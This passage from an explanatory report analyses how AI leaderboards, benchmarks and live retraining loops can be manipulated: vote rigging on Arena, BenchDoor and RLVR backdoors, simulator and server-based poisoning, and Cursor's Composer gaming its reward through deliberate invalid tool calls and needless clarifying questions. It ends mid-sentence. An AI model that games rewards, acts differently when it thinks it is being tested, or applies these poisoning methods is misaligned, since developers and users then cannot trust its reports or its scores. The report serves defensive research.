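Both measures are especially useful for tests of hacking ability, where breaking the test environment may be easier than breaking the intended target. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target. Weak isolation can spoil a score, and it has also let some agents under test reach real outside systems.

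For other benchmarks, Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 30 questions. One of the easiest checks is to submit an empty answer to every task. If an empty answer earns points on a task, that task's scoring logic is flawed.

### Can dishonest votes move a public ranking?

A ranking based on votes has no scoring program for a model to tamper with, but it depends on strangers. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. Arena converts the votes into a score $r_i$ for each model, chosen so that the probability of model $i$ beating model $j$ is close to

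$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the preference-training losses.

The attack depends on recognising which model wrote an answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that asking "Who are you?" revealed a model's name or maker more than 90 per cent of the time. Arena already discarded votes on answers that named the model, so the researchers looked for a subtler method. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. With the best prompts, the classifier could tell most target models from the others with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

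The team then simulated the attack on about 1.7 million real votes, without touching the live site. The attacker votes for the target (or against it, to push it down) when the classifier recognises it, and otherwise doesn't vote. The team assumed the classifier was 95 per cent accurate.

| Change in the simulated ranking | Dishonest votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
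| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues summarise the attack as taking roughly a thousand votes. That understates the work, because the attacker cannot choose which models appear and has to submit dozens of prompts for each useful vote. They also write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in one of their own results it took 3,125.

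The number of prompts matters because a website can make each one more expensive. If the attack takes $N$ prompts, the site allows $m$ per account, and an account, a prompt and the classifier cost $c_a$, $c_p$ and $c_d$, then

$$\text{total cost}=\lceil N/m\rceil\,c_a+N\,c_p+c_d.$$

With no protections, an attacker needs only one account, and the main expense is the classifier, at about $440. If the site limited each account to 100 prompts, moving from second to first place would take 450 accounts. If the site also ignored votes on repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare the classifier for each new prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts.

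This last protection may be weaker than it looks. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained one classifier to recognise 25 models. They tested it on real Arena answers from three models, using two sets of 30 new prompts. In each set, it identified each model in 22 to 30 of the 30 answers.

### Votes that never mention the target

Min and colleagues also found that the attacker doesn't need to wait for the target model to appear. Arena calculates all the scores together. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of votes between models $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ the number that model $i$ won. The fitted scores then satisfy, for every model,

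$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=w_i.$$

Suppose the target, model $i$, has often played model $j$. If the attacker votes for $j$ in its battles with other models, $r_j$ goes up and $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ goes down. The target's record $w_i$ hasn't changed, so $r_i$ must rise for the equation to hold again. The target's past wins now count as wins against a stronger opponent. The attacker can also vote against the model one place above the target.

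In an idealised simulation, 20,000 votes of this kind raised the targets by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in the targets' own battles. A target gained five or six places even if it never appeared in a new battle. Up to 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the effect by only about one place.

Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's ranking, but their main results use 20,000 votes and an attacker who knows every model's name. Many of the targets were also well down the ranking, where models are easier to move. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 real votes, an attacker who saw only the public scores raised the target by an average of three places, and one with the full voting history raised it by five.

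### How Arena is protected

In early 2025, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast a person could vote, and some detection of malicious users. Huang and colleagues, who had warned Arena in August 2024 and worked with it on defences, reported that it was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking at that time.

Careful attackers are difficult to detect. A statistical test that compares one person's votes with those of ordinary users catches attackers who vote at random when the target model is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking in those battles. Arena could publish slightly altered scores to trap them, but then everyone would see a less accurate ranking. In Min and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who voted normally a fifth of the time reduced the detection rate to 20 per cent and lost less than 15 per cent of the gain.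 Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results helped only partly, since targets still climbed six or seven places under the strictest filter, compared with nine or ten under the loosest.

Arena's current public documents mostly describe statistical safeguards. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated 30 April 2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation. Its *FAQ* says that votes count only if they are cast while the models are anonymous, and that people may vote as often as they like. Neither document mentions bot checks, logins or per-account limits, so outsiders cannot judge how well those protections work today.

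Other changes affect an attacker indirectly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking has included votes from ordinary chats since May 2026, which the site turns into comparisons between two random models. An attacker therefore has more honest votes to outweigh. Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which helps readers see when a one-place lead means little.

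A separate ranking for agents, launched in June 2026, uses signs of user satisfaction such as file downloads and repeated attempts. These are harder to fake than a single click, but they still come from users. In October, Arena began using an LLM judge to decide whether an agent's commands had failed, so attacks on LLM judges may now affect that ranking too.

People outside AI companies can also have a financial reason to attack, because prediction markets let users bet on which company will have the top model. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* reports about $1.95 million in combined trading on November 2026's winner across two markets. Under the contract terms in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026), Arena's ranking settles the bet. A bettor needs the ranking to be wrong only at the moment of settlement, and a tiny difference between the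 top two models can be enough.

### Better rankings without fake votes

A company can also improve its ranking with honest votes, by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance shifted each score by about 5 points, the highest score would on average be about 10 points above the true value. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage would be genuine, but nobody could tell how much from the best score alone.

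Arena still lets companies test several versions of a model, but it now labels the resulting score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release. This is a good remedy because the new votes played no part in choosing the version, so the lucky errors won't repeat.

A company can also enter a different model from the one it releases. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. When a company lets the public use a model on Arena before its wider release, Arena now requires written confirmation that the released model is identical to the one on Arena.

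Companies that see more of Arena's data may gain a further advantage. Cohere, an AI company that worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. ArenaHard uses an LLM judge, so this result doesn't show how much the model would have gained among human voters. Cohere also criticised Arena for showing some companies' models far more often than others'. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience.

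### A higher score as bait

A poisoned dataset harms nobody until a developer trains on it. Most backdoor attacks try to leave the model's ordinary performance unchanged, which helps to hide the backdoor but gives developers no reason to choose the data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes BenchDoor, an attack that supplies a reason by making the data improve a benchmark score. It has to meet two conditions:

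$$\mathrm{Score}(M_{\mathrm{new}},B)-\mathrm{Score}(M_{\mathrm{old}},B)>0
\quad\text{and}\quad
\mathrm{ASR}(M_{\mathrm{new}},T)\ \text{is high}.$$

$M_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the developer's baseline model, $M_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the model trained on the attacker's data, and $B$ is the benchmark. $T$ is a separate set of inputs that contain the trigger, and $\mathrm{ASR}$ is the attack success rate on $T$.

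The researchers tried the attack on three tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the trigger was a change in how the options were labelled, and the model was meant to respond by picking option A. In a test of classifying tweets, the model was meant to label any text about AI "negative". On FalseReject, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the model was meant to refuse questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. The attacker poisoned 5 per cent of the data for MMLU, 10 per cent for the tweets and 2 per cent for FalseReject.

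The five scenarios differ in what the attacker controls and how the developer uses it. The table gives the range of results for each scenario across the three tasks and two models.

| Scenario | Gain in benchmark score, in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker poisons a training set, and the benchmark's test questions are clean | 2.3 to 37.3 | 92–100% |
| The attacker poisons the test questions, and the developer trains on them | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87–100% |
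| The same, but an LLM first rewrites the questions | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94–100% |
| The same, but the developer also removes rewritten questions that are too close to the originals | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90–100% |
| The attacker controls both a training set and the test questions, and the developer keeps the two apart | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82–100% |

All 30 combinations met both conditions. But the improvement that attracts the developer must come from the unpoisoned examples, because adding more poison made the gain smaller when the test questions were clean. In that scenario, the gain on MMLU was only 2.3 points for one model and 3.6 for the other. A clean dataset of similar quality would do at least as well, so the attacker has to offer something that developers can't easily get elsewhere.

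An attacker who controls both the training set and the test can avoid this difficulty. For MMLU, the attacker used four wordings of the instructions, each linked to one position of the correct answer. Both models trained on this data learned to use the wording as a clue and scored over 99 per cent. The test contained no backdoor examples, so a developer who searched it for poisoned examples would find none.

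### Why rewriting and filtering don't remove the poison

Developers often have an LLM rewrite existing examples to produce more training data. This rewriting removed all the rare-word triggers and almost all the invisible characters, because the sentences meant the same without them. But it kept the unusual option labels every time and the AI topic at least 99.6 per cent of the time. An attacker would therefore do better to choose a trigger that is part of the text's meaning or format.

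Decontamination, the removal of training examples that resemble test questions, didn't stop the attack either. The filter compares sequences of words and doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so a poisoned question passes if its wording has changed enough.

The researchers also tested two filters meant to detect poisoned examples. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other flags answers to which the trained model still assigns low probability. When allowed to flag at most 5 per cent of clean examples, the first filter caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned MMLU questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks. The second did even worse because the model had learned the poisoned answers unusually well. For the tweets and FalseReject, it rated nearly every poisoned example as less suspicious than nearly every clean one.

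A filter that flags the most easily learned answers might therefore work very well here. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but don't test it, so their results don't show that the poison is undetectable. Such a filter would probably also remove many easy, honest examples, and an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

### Limits of the BenchDoor results

The main experiments used models with about 3 and 4 billion weights, trained by direct imitation of the examples. Each combination had only one run, so chance may account for some of the differences between scenarios. The success rate also depended on how much of the training data was poisoned. With the tweets, poisoning 1 per cent of an independent training set gave the attack a success rate of 99 per cent on the Qwen model. When the same model was trained on poisoned test questions or rewritten versions of them, the rate stayed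 below 8 per cent even when 2 per cent of the data was poisoned.

DPO weakened the attack considerably. With the preference pairs that favour a negative stance towards AI, the attack success rate rose from 1 to 30 per cent on a model with 2.8 billion parameters and from 1 to 7 per cent on one with 7 billion. Although the backdoor mostly failed on the larger model, its benchmark score still rose by 18.3 points, which would have been enough to serve as bait.

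*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* treats a higher score as a reason for developers to use the data, but doesn't test whether they would. Reputation, price and company rules also influence that decision. Even if developers don't train on the data, a poisoned benchmark can do harm through agents that rewrite their own instructions or code to improve a score, since these agents can absorb the poison without any change in their weights.

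### When a score decides what gets released

Suppose Heron's maker compares two checkpoints and releases the one with the higher score. Checkpoint A solves a share $a$ of the tasks. Checkpoint B solves a smaller share $b$, but also gets credit for a share $h$ of the tasks it fails, because it has learned to exploit the scorer. B's measured score is $b+(1-b)h$, so B wins if

$$h>\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

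If model A solves 60 per cent of a benchmark's tasks and model B solves 50 per cent, B has to cheat on more than 20 per cent of the tasks it fails to outscore A. If A solves 62 per cent and B solves 60 per cent, just over 5 per cent is enough. Successive checkpoints often differ only slightly, so even rare cheating can decide which one users get.

On a benchmark with 500 tasks, a difference of 2 points is also only 10 tasks, so someone who contributed 11 tasks and rigged them in B's favour could reverse the result. Even without rigging, the comparison would be unreliable, since a score of 60 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A company that releases whichever checkpoint is slightly ahead is therefore choosing partly at random, and an attacker only has to bias that choice.

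A flaw that both checkpoints exploit equally causes a different problem. The measured gap between them shrinks to

$$(a-b)(1-h).$$

At $h=0.9$, a real difference of 10 points appears as 1 point. The better checkpoint still scores higher on average, but chance can easily hide this. With the near-perfect exploits that BenchJack found, the benchmark could hardly distinguish good checkpoints from bad ones.

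Poisoned data can make this kind of check work in the attacker's favour. All 30 BenchDoor combinations raised the score, so a rule that approves any improvement would have approved all 30 backdoored models. A clean benchmark without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor, and a poisoned one can be worse because it marks the attacker's answer as correct. With 5 per cent of the MMLU questions poisoned, a model that answered every question truthfully would score at most 95 per cent, while one with the backdoor could score 100 per cent.

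The error can also carry over into later versions. If Heron's maker continues training from the winning checkpoint, the next version starts with any cheating habit that helped that checkpoint win. Lyu and colleagues found that training reinforces a trick once the model produces it often enough, and selecting a checkpoint that already uses the trick makes this more likely. Repairing the benchmark afterwards makes new scores more reliable, but the maker must also retest the older checkpoints and may have to restart training from one that didn't cheat.

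## What changes when a model is retrained on live use?

A company can retrain a model on live use without asking users for ratings. It records what they do after each answer, such as keeping or undoing an edit, and infers the reward from that. Nearly every session then yields feedback, so the company can retrain within hours, and anyone with an account influences the training by using the product.

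### How Cursor retrains its coding model

Cursor retrains models on live use, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning. It first used the method for Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, and in March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described its use for Composer, a coding agent. They prefer live use because a practice environment can imitate a programmer's computer much better than it can imitate the programmer. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes tell a practice environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in the two.

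At the start of each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor converts billions of tokens of this use into rewards. An edit that stays in the user's code raises the reward, and a dissatisfied reply from the user lowers it. Cursor then adjusts the weights and tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours.

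Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the training stays on-policy, which means that the model learns from answers written by its current version. Jackson and colleagues expect that older answers would make the training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The inferred rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

In a trial with Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or a margin of error. The first two figures measure the same things as the reward, so they are better evidence that training raised the reward than that the code improved.

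Other coding companies work in a similar way. Cognition says that everything in one of its training runs came from its live product or from feedback from real users. Cursor has changed since March. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it became Grok Build on 30 November, though it kept its harness. The account of Composer may therefore not fit its successor.

### How Composer cheated

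One of the two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards was to make invalid tool calls on purpose. Cursor originally discarded any record containing an invalid call, such as a garbled command to open a file. Composer began making these calls when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those records and treating them as bad examples.

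Composer also gamed the reward by asking needless questions. Part of the reward depends on the edits that the model makes, so a response without an edit carries no risk of a penalty. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept favoring them even when they were unnecessary, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

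Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and react badly when they don't get it, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. They acknowledge that this works only if the reward captures what users want, and in both of their examples it didn't. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those records. Staff noticed the needless questions because they were watching the edit rate as well as the reward.

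### What if the user is the attacker?

The bug-report argument also depends on users wanting good code. Jackson and colleagues report no test with hostile users, so what follows is inference from how the loop works.

Suppose an attacker wants Heron to write code that skips a security check. The attacker keeps every edit that has the flaw and undoes every edit that doesn't. Honest users keep a share $k_c$ of the clean edits and $k_f$ of the flawed ones. Attackers account for a share $a$ of the sessions in which the flaw can occur, and everyone sees flawed edits equally often. If a kept edit earns a reward of one and an undone edit earns zero, the average reward for a flawed edit exceeds that for a clean one by

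$$a-(1-a)(k_c-k_f).$$

Training favours the flaw when users as a whole, including attackers, keep flawed edits more often than clean ones. Suppose attackers keep every flawed edit and undo every clean one. If honest users keep 80 per cent of clean edits and 60 per cent of flawed ones, attackers need more than a sixth of the sessions, which is unrealistic for most products. If only one honest user in a thousand notices the flaw and undoes the edit, attackers need only about 0.1 per cent of the sessions.

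Cursor's argument therefore works for faults that users notice, such as a crash, but a missing security check produces no bug report because the program runs normally. Noise gives the company some protection, since it could easily hide a difference in reward as small as 0.1 per cent. An attacker would do better to target code for a rarely used library, where a few accounts could supply most of the sessions.

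The attacker also needs Heron to write the flawed code, and can ask for it. The reward would then also have to change Heron's answers to ordinary requests. In experiments with explicit ratings, this carry-over was strong for insecure code and weak for invented facts, but those experiments used a different training method.

A five-hour retraining cycle lets an attacker try an attack, examine the next checkpoint and adjust on the same day. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, but those tests check for general regressions. If a model can recognise a simulated environment, as Cassano describes, it may also behave differently in the tests than with users.

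Poisoned feedback could spread beyond the product that collected it. Cursor has announced that it is training a larger model with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, using both companies' data. The two had already worked together on a model released in July, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). If the combined data include live feedback, hostile users of Cursor's coding tool could affect people who have never used it.

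### OpenClaw-RL turns replies into training signals

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from BenchJack's) presents an open-source framework that trains agents, including the personal agent OpenClaw, while people use them. The model runs on a central server, and users' agents send it requests. Whatever happens after the model acts serves as feedback, such as the user's next message, a test result or a program's error message. An LLM judge reads the action and what followed, then votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neither. The majority vote becomes the reward.

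The judge also looks for corrections. If a user writes that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge turns this into a short hint. The server adds the hint to the original prompt and uses the same model to recalculate the probability of each possible token at each point in its answer. Training then moves the model towards producing those probabilities without the hint. A correction can therefore affect specific words in an answer, while a kept edit only marks the whole answer as good.

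Wang and colleagues tested retraining on live use with three simulated users who shared a model with 4 billion weights. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in the opening message of a session. With both rewards and hints, the model learned to satisfy them from its first response after an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for rewards alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Sharing a model also made learning faster, since training a separate one for each user took 15 sessions.

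The experiment included no attackers, but the design seems to give them more influence than Cursor's does. A user can state what the model should learn instead of only approving an answer. So can anyone who writes a web page or program, because tool output also counts as feedback. For example, an error message that recommends a particular software package could become a hint. In the test with simulated users, the server updated the weights after every 16 samples, so one busy user could fill a whole batch, whereas one Cursor user contributes a tiny part of billions of tokens. The three simulated users had compatible preferences, so the test can't show what happens when one user's preference harms another user.

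Two features that keep the training stable might also slow an attack. The server generates several candidate hints and picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. It also limits how far a hint can push any one token, counting any change in probability greater than a factor of about 2.7 as 2.7. An attacker who repeated a mild correction over many sessions could stay within both limits.

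### The case for learning that never stops

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that freezing a system at release is often a mistake if it was trained by reinforcement learning, is too limited to behave perfectly in a complex world, and still receives a reward signal after release. A frozen system gets worse as the world changes, which they say happens in four ways: the system's own actions alter its surroundings (as when recommendations change people's tastes), outside conditions shift, the goals change, and situations arise that never occurred in training. They conclude that the best system would keep learning indefinitely.

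One example is Cursor's Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. At the time, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next update. Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Another example is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers and passengers with a system that learned from each outcome. Lyft credits the system with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. These gains are substantial, but they don't show how much a single round of training on live data would have achieved.

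To the objection that fixed systems are safer because developers can test them thoroughly, Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case the learning goes wrong. This is a reasonable answer for accidents, but they consider only a failing sensor that poisons the reward signal, not a person who does it deliberately. They also limit their argument to reward signals that "can be trusted", and they count the acceptance of suggestions as reliable feedback.

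How far a company can trust its feedback depends partly on how hard that feedback is to fake. Faking a completed ride takes a driver, a passenger and a fare, while accepting a bad edit takes almost no effort. On common code, an attacker would still be far outnumbered by honest users, and would have to make about 400,000 requests a day to account for even 0.1 per cent of Tab's traffic. The argument for continual learning is much weaker for rare requests that affect security, where feedback is both easy to fake and scarce.

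Behdin and colleagues would also prefer the system to decide when and how to update. That would remove one of the few points where a person might examine the new data.

### Backdoors through checkable rewards

A company that distrusts its users can train on tasks whose answers a program checks, but an attacker may supply some of those tasks. In the threat model of *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attacker adds tasks to a training set but cannot change the checking program and doesn't know which model the victim will train.

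Both this attack and the amplification of older backdoors exploit the way training compares attempts at the same task. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives attempt $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $r$ is the list of rewards for the group and $\mathrm{std}$ is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If four succeed, each success gets only 1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

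Each poisoned task combines an ordinary problem, such as a mathematics question, with a harmful request, and instructs the model to choose at random between answering both and refusing both. The checking program grades only the answer to the ordinary problem, so an attempt that complies with the harmful request can earn the reward, while a refusal earns nothing. Training then makes the model more likely to comply whenever these instructions appear, so the instructions become the backdoor's trigger.

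The attacker tries many candidate tasks on several open models and keeps the 200 whose results vary most. If a share $p$ of attempts earns the reward, the standard deviation of the results is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The attacker wants an even split for much the same reason as the user who rates false answers does. When the tasks were not selected this way, the success rate fell by 16 to 19 points on three tests.

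The table gives results for training on mathematics, where the 200 tasks made up about 2 per cent of the data.

| Model | Harmful answers with trigger, after clean training | Harmful answers with trigger, after poisoned training | Benchmark score, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 → 63.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 → 68.1 |
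| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 → 21.2 |
| Llama 3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 → 38.1 |

The attack is strong. Across mathematics, science and programming, the trigger's success rate rose by about 55 percentage points on average after training. The paper's summary figure, an average loss of safety of 73 per cent, is higher than these results suggest. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as cleanly trained ones.

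Ordinary fine-tuning needed only about 50 examples to plant a similar backdoor, but the reinforcement-learning version was harder to contain. On harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those used to plant it, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a fine-tuned backdoor planted with 200 examples. Two backdoor defences cut the fine-tuned version's success rate to below 30 per cent but left the reinforcement-learning version's at around 60 per cent.

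The attack's main weakness is its long trigger, which the researchers acknowledge makes it easier to detect. A developer who searched a mathematics dataset for harmful requests would probably find the poisoned tasks quickly. The method only makes a model comply with harmful requests, so it doesn't show that an attacker could use checkable rewards to plant subtler faults.

Someone who supplies the practice environment may not need to alter the tasks. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, planted backdoors in agents for robotics and Atari games through a simulator that never saw or changed the rewards. The simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulator carries out a normal action instead and continues. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its next several actions with random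 ones, which usually ruins the attempt. The agent therefore learns from the unaltered reward to obey the trigger. In one test, the trigger made a real wheeled robot accelerate into another at an intersection. These experiments do not show that the method works on language models, but the supplier of a coding environment also controls what happens after each command.

### Clean training can strengthen an old backdoor

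The starting checkpoint remains a risk even when no one has tampered with the tasks or environment used for retraining. In the November 2026 experiments by Lai and colleagues, an attacker planted examples that taught a model to forward questions to the attacker's server, and reinforcement learning free of tampering strengthened that behavior. After planting the examples, the attacker only had to keep the server running and needed no access to the later tasks, rewards or training process.

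The change can be sudden. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, made no calls to the server during the first 144 steps of training, so a developer who checked it at step 100 would have found nothing. By step 300 it was calling the server in nearly every response to a training task. The advantage formula helps explain this. On a hard problem, the one attempt that uses the server may be the only one to succeed, so training strongly reinforces it.

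The backdoor raises scores on ordinary measures of progress, so training appears to be succeeding. In one run, Qwen's accuracy on its training tasks rose from 44 to 97 per cent while its rate of calls to the server rose from 2 to 97 per cent. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the attacker's answers.

With a trigger, the attack needs very few planted examples and is harder to notice. Lai and colleagues used 30 examples for Qwen and 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. After reinforcement learning, Qwen called the server on about 30 per cent of unfamiliar questions with the trigger and on none without it. Haiku did so on about 73 per cent with the trigger and about 7 per cent without it.

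The server can also change the model's behaviour in ways that last after the model stops calling it. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, with an instruction to copy it. Qwen did so, and training reinforced the advertisement along with the answer. The share of Qwen's answers to unrelated printer questions that mentioned the brand rose from 7 to 68 per cent. When the server added insecure code instead, the share of Qwen's own programs with that flaw rose from 6 to 72 per cent, counting only responses in which Qwen hadn't called the server. Without planted examples, the share stayed at 2 per cent.

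These attacks were weaker on some other models. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement, though it still forwarded questions. On a model with 30 billion parameters, 50 planted examples raised insecure code only from 12 to 22 per cent. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the server had a stored answer to every question in the training and test sets. If a company trained on private tasks, the attacker would need a better model than the victim's, which may not exist if the victim's model is among the strongest.

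Continuous retraining can strengthen a hidden behavior over repeated cycles, because each cycle starts from the last checkpoint and reinforces whatever earns reward. The first checkpoint may also come from another company, as when Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. A clean test of such a model before training would not rule out the kind of attack that Lai and colleagues describe, though this example is not evidence of a backdoor in Kimi.

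### When can learning recover from poisoned data?

If honest data keep arriving, they might eventually correct the damage from poisoned data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies when this happens. In its setup, a model learns from $T$ batches of data in turn, and an attacker poisons $K$ of them. As the model fits each new batch, a penalty limits how far its weights move from their previous values.

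A simple average shows why the attacker's persistence matters. Suppose a system estimates a number by averaging the $T$ batches, and the attacker shifts the result of each poisoned batch by $s$. The final error is

$$\frac{Ks}{T}.$$

If the attacker poisons ten batches and stops, the error shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, but if the attacker poisons 1 per cent of all batches forever, the error stays at $0.01s$. Random noise partly cancels out, so if the attacker adds independent noise of variance $M$ to every batch, the variance of the average is $M/T$, which shrinks unless $M$ grows as fast as $T$.

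Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$ and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed limit. They call it bounded if $M$, its permitted strength in each batch, grows more slowly than $T$, and unbounded if $M$ grows at least as fast. They also distinguish attacks that push the data in a consistent direction from those that add noise averaging to zero.

| Frequency | Strength | Consistent direction? | Does learning converge on the right answer? |
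|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, with a defence that discards suspicious batches |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, and a suitable penalty makes it faster |

"No guarantee" means that, in some cases, no penalty of this kind can ensure recovery. It doesn't mean that every such attack succeeds.

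The defence against rare, strong attacks compares the last two updates in a way that removes the influence of everything before them. If the difference is too large, the system discards both updates and returns to the earlier weights. The remaining error is at most proportional to $K^2/(\epsilon T)$, where $\epsilon$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. In the example of the average, a shift of roughly $\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$ can escape detection, so $K$ of them cause an error of about $K\sqrt{T/\epsilon}/T$, and its square is $K^2/(\epsilon T)$.

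Hu and Duan tested this defence on two image-recognition datasets, each split into 100 batches, ten of them poisoned. The defence detected every attack on both datasets. On the dataset where they trained only the last layer of an existing model, accuracy stayed close to that of a model that hadn't been attacked. Accuracy alone had given little sign of the poisoning. A test with 100 batches can't confirm the distinction between frequent and infrequent attacks, which depends on what happens as the number of batches keeps growing.

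The guarantees don't carry over directly to language models, because they assume a linear model, one correct set of weights that never changes, and an attacker who alters only the labels. Hu and Duan point out that large networks can behave almost linearly when their weights move little. But a model like Composer also writes the answers it learns from, so poisoning one batch changes the data in the next. The theory also assumes that the attacker wants to increase the model's overall error, while a backdoor can leave average performance almost unchanged. The exact form of the defence would also be impractical, because it stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or roughly $10^{20}$ for a model with 7 billion. Approximations can reduce this greatly.

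The theory still helps identify the hardest case, which is a frequent, bounded attack in a consistent direction. A user who approves the same insecure code in every training cycle makes such an attack, and no guarantee covers it. Hu and Duan explain that the system cannot statistically distinguish this attack from a real change in the data, and following real changes is the reason Behdin and colleagues want deployed systems to keep learning.

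## How can an agent be corrupted by what it learns from its own work?

An attacker can corrupt an agent without retraining it by influencing the lessons it saves from its work. In experiments, attackers have done this with three doctored records, a single hidden instruction or a benchmark of five tasks. But the results vary widely between models, and some of the highest figures come from tests that favoured the attacker.

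### Learning with fixed weights

Suppose Heron has just fixed the payroll program. A model reviews the trajectory and decides whether the work went well. That model or another then extracts a lesson, for example that the tests run only from the project's top folder. The system stores the lesson and adds it to Heron's input when a similar task comes up.

An agent can store a lesson as a memory (a note about a fact or an earlier event), a skill, or an instruction in the system prompt that affects every task. Some agents also write their own tools, which are small programs they run later, or edit parts of their own harness. Companies have already tried to plant memories in people's assistants for commercial gain.

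Lessons can spread between users. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) distinguishes systems that build skills for one user, such as the open-source Hermes Agent, from systems that pool many users' sessions, such as SkillClaw. An attacker can reach a shared pool with an ordinary account, but to reach one user's private skills, the attacker has to take over that user's account or place text where the agent will read it.

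A poisoned lesson does harm only if several things happen in turn. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, write the chance of failure on a later task roughly as

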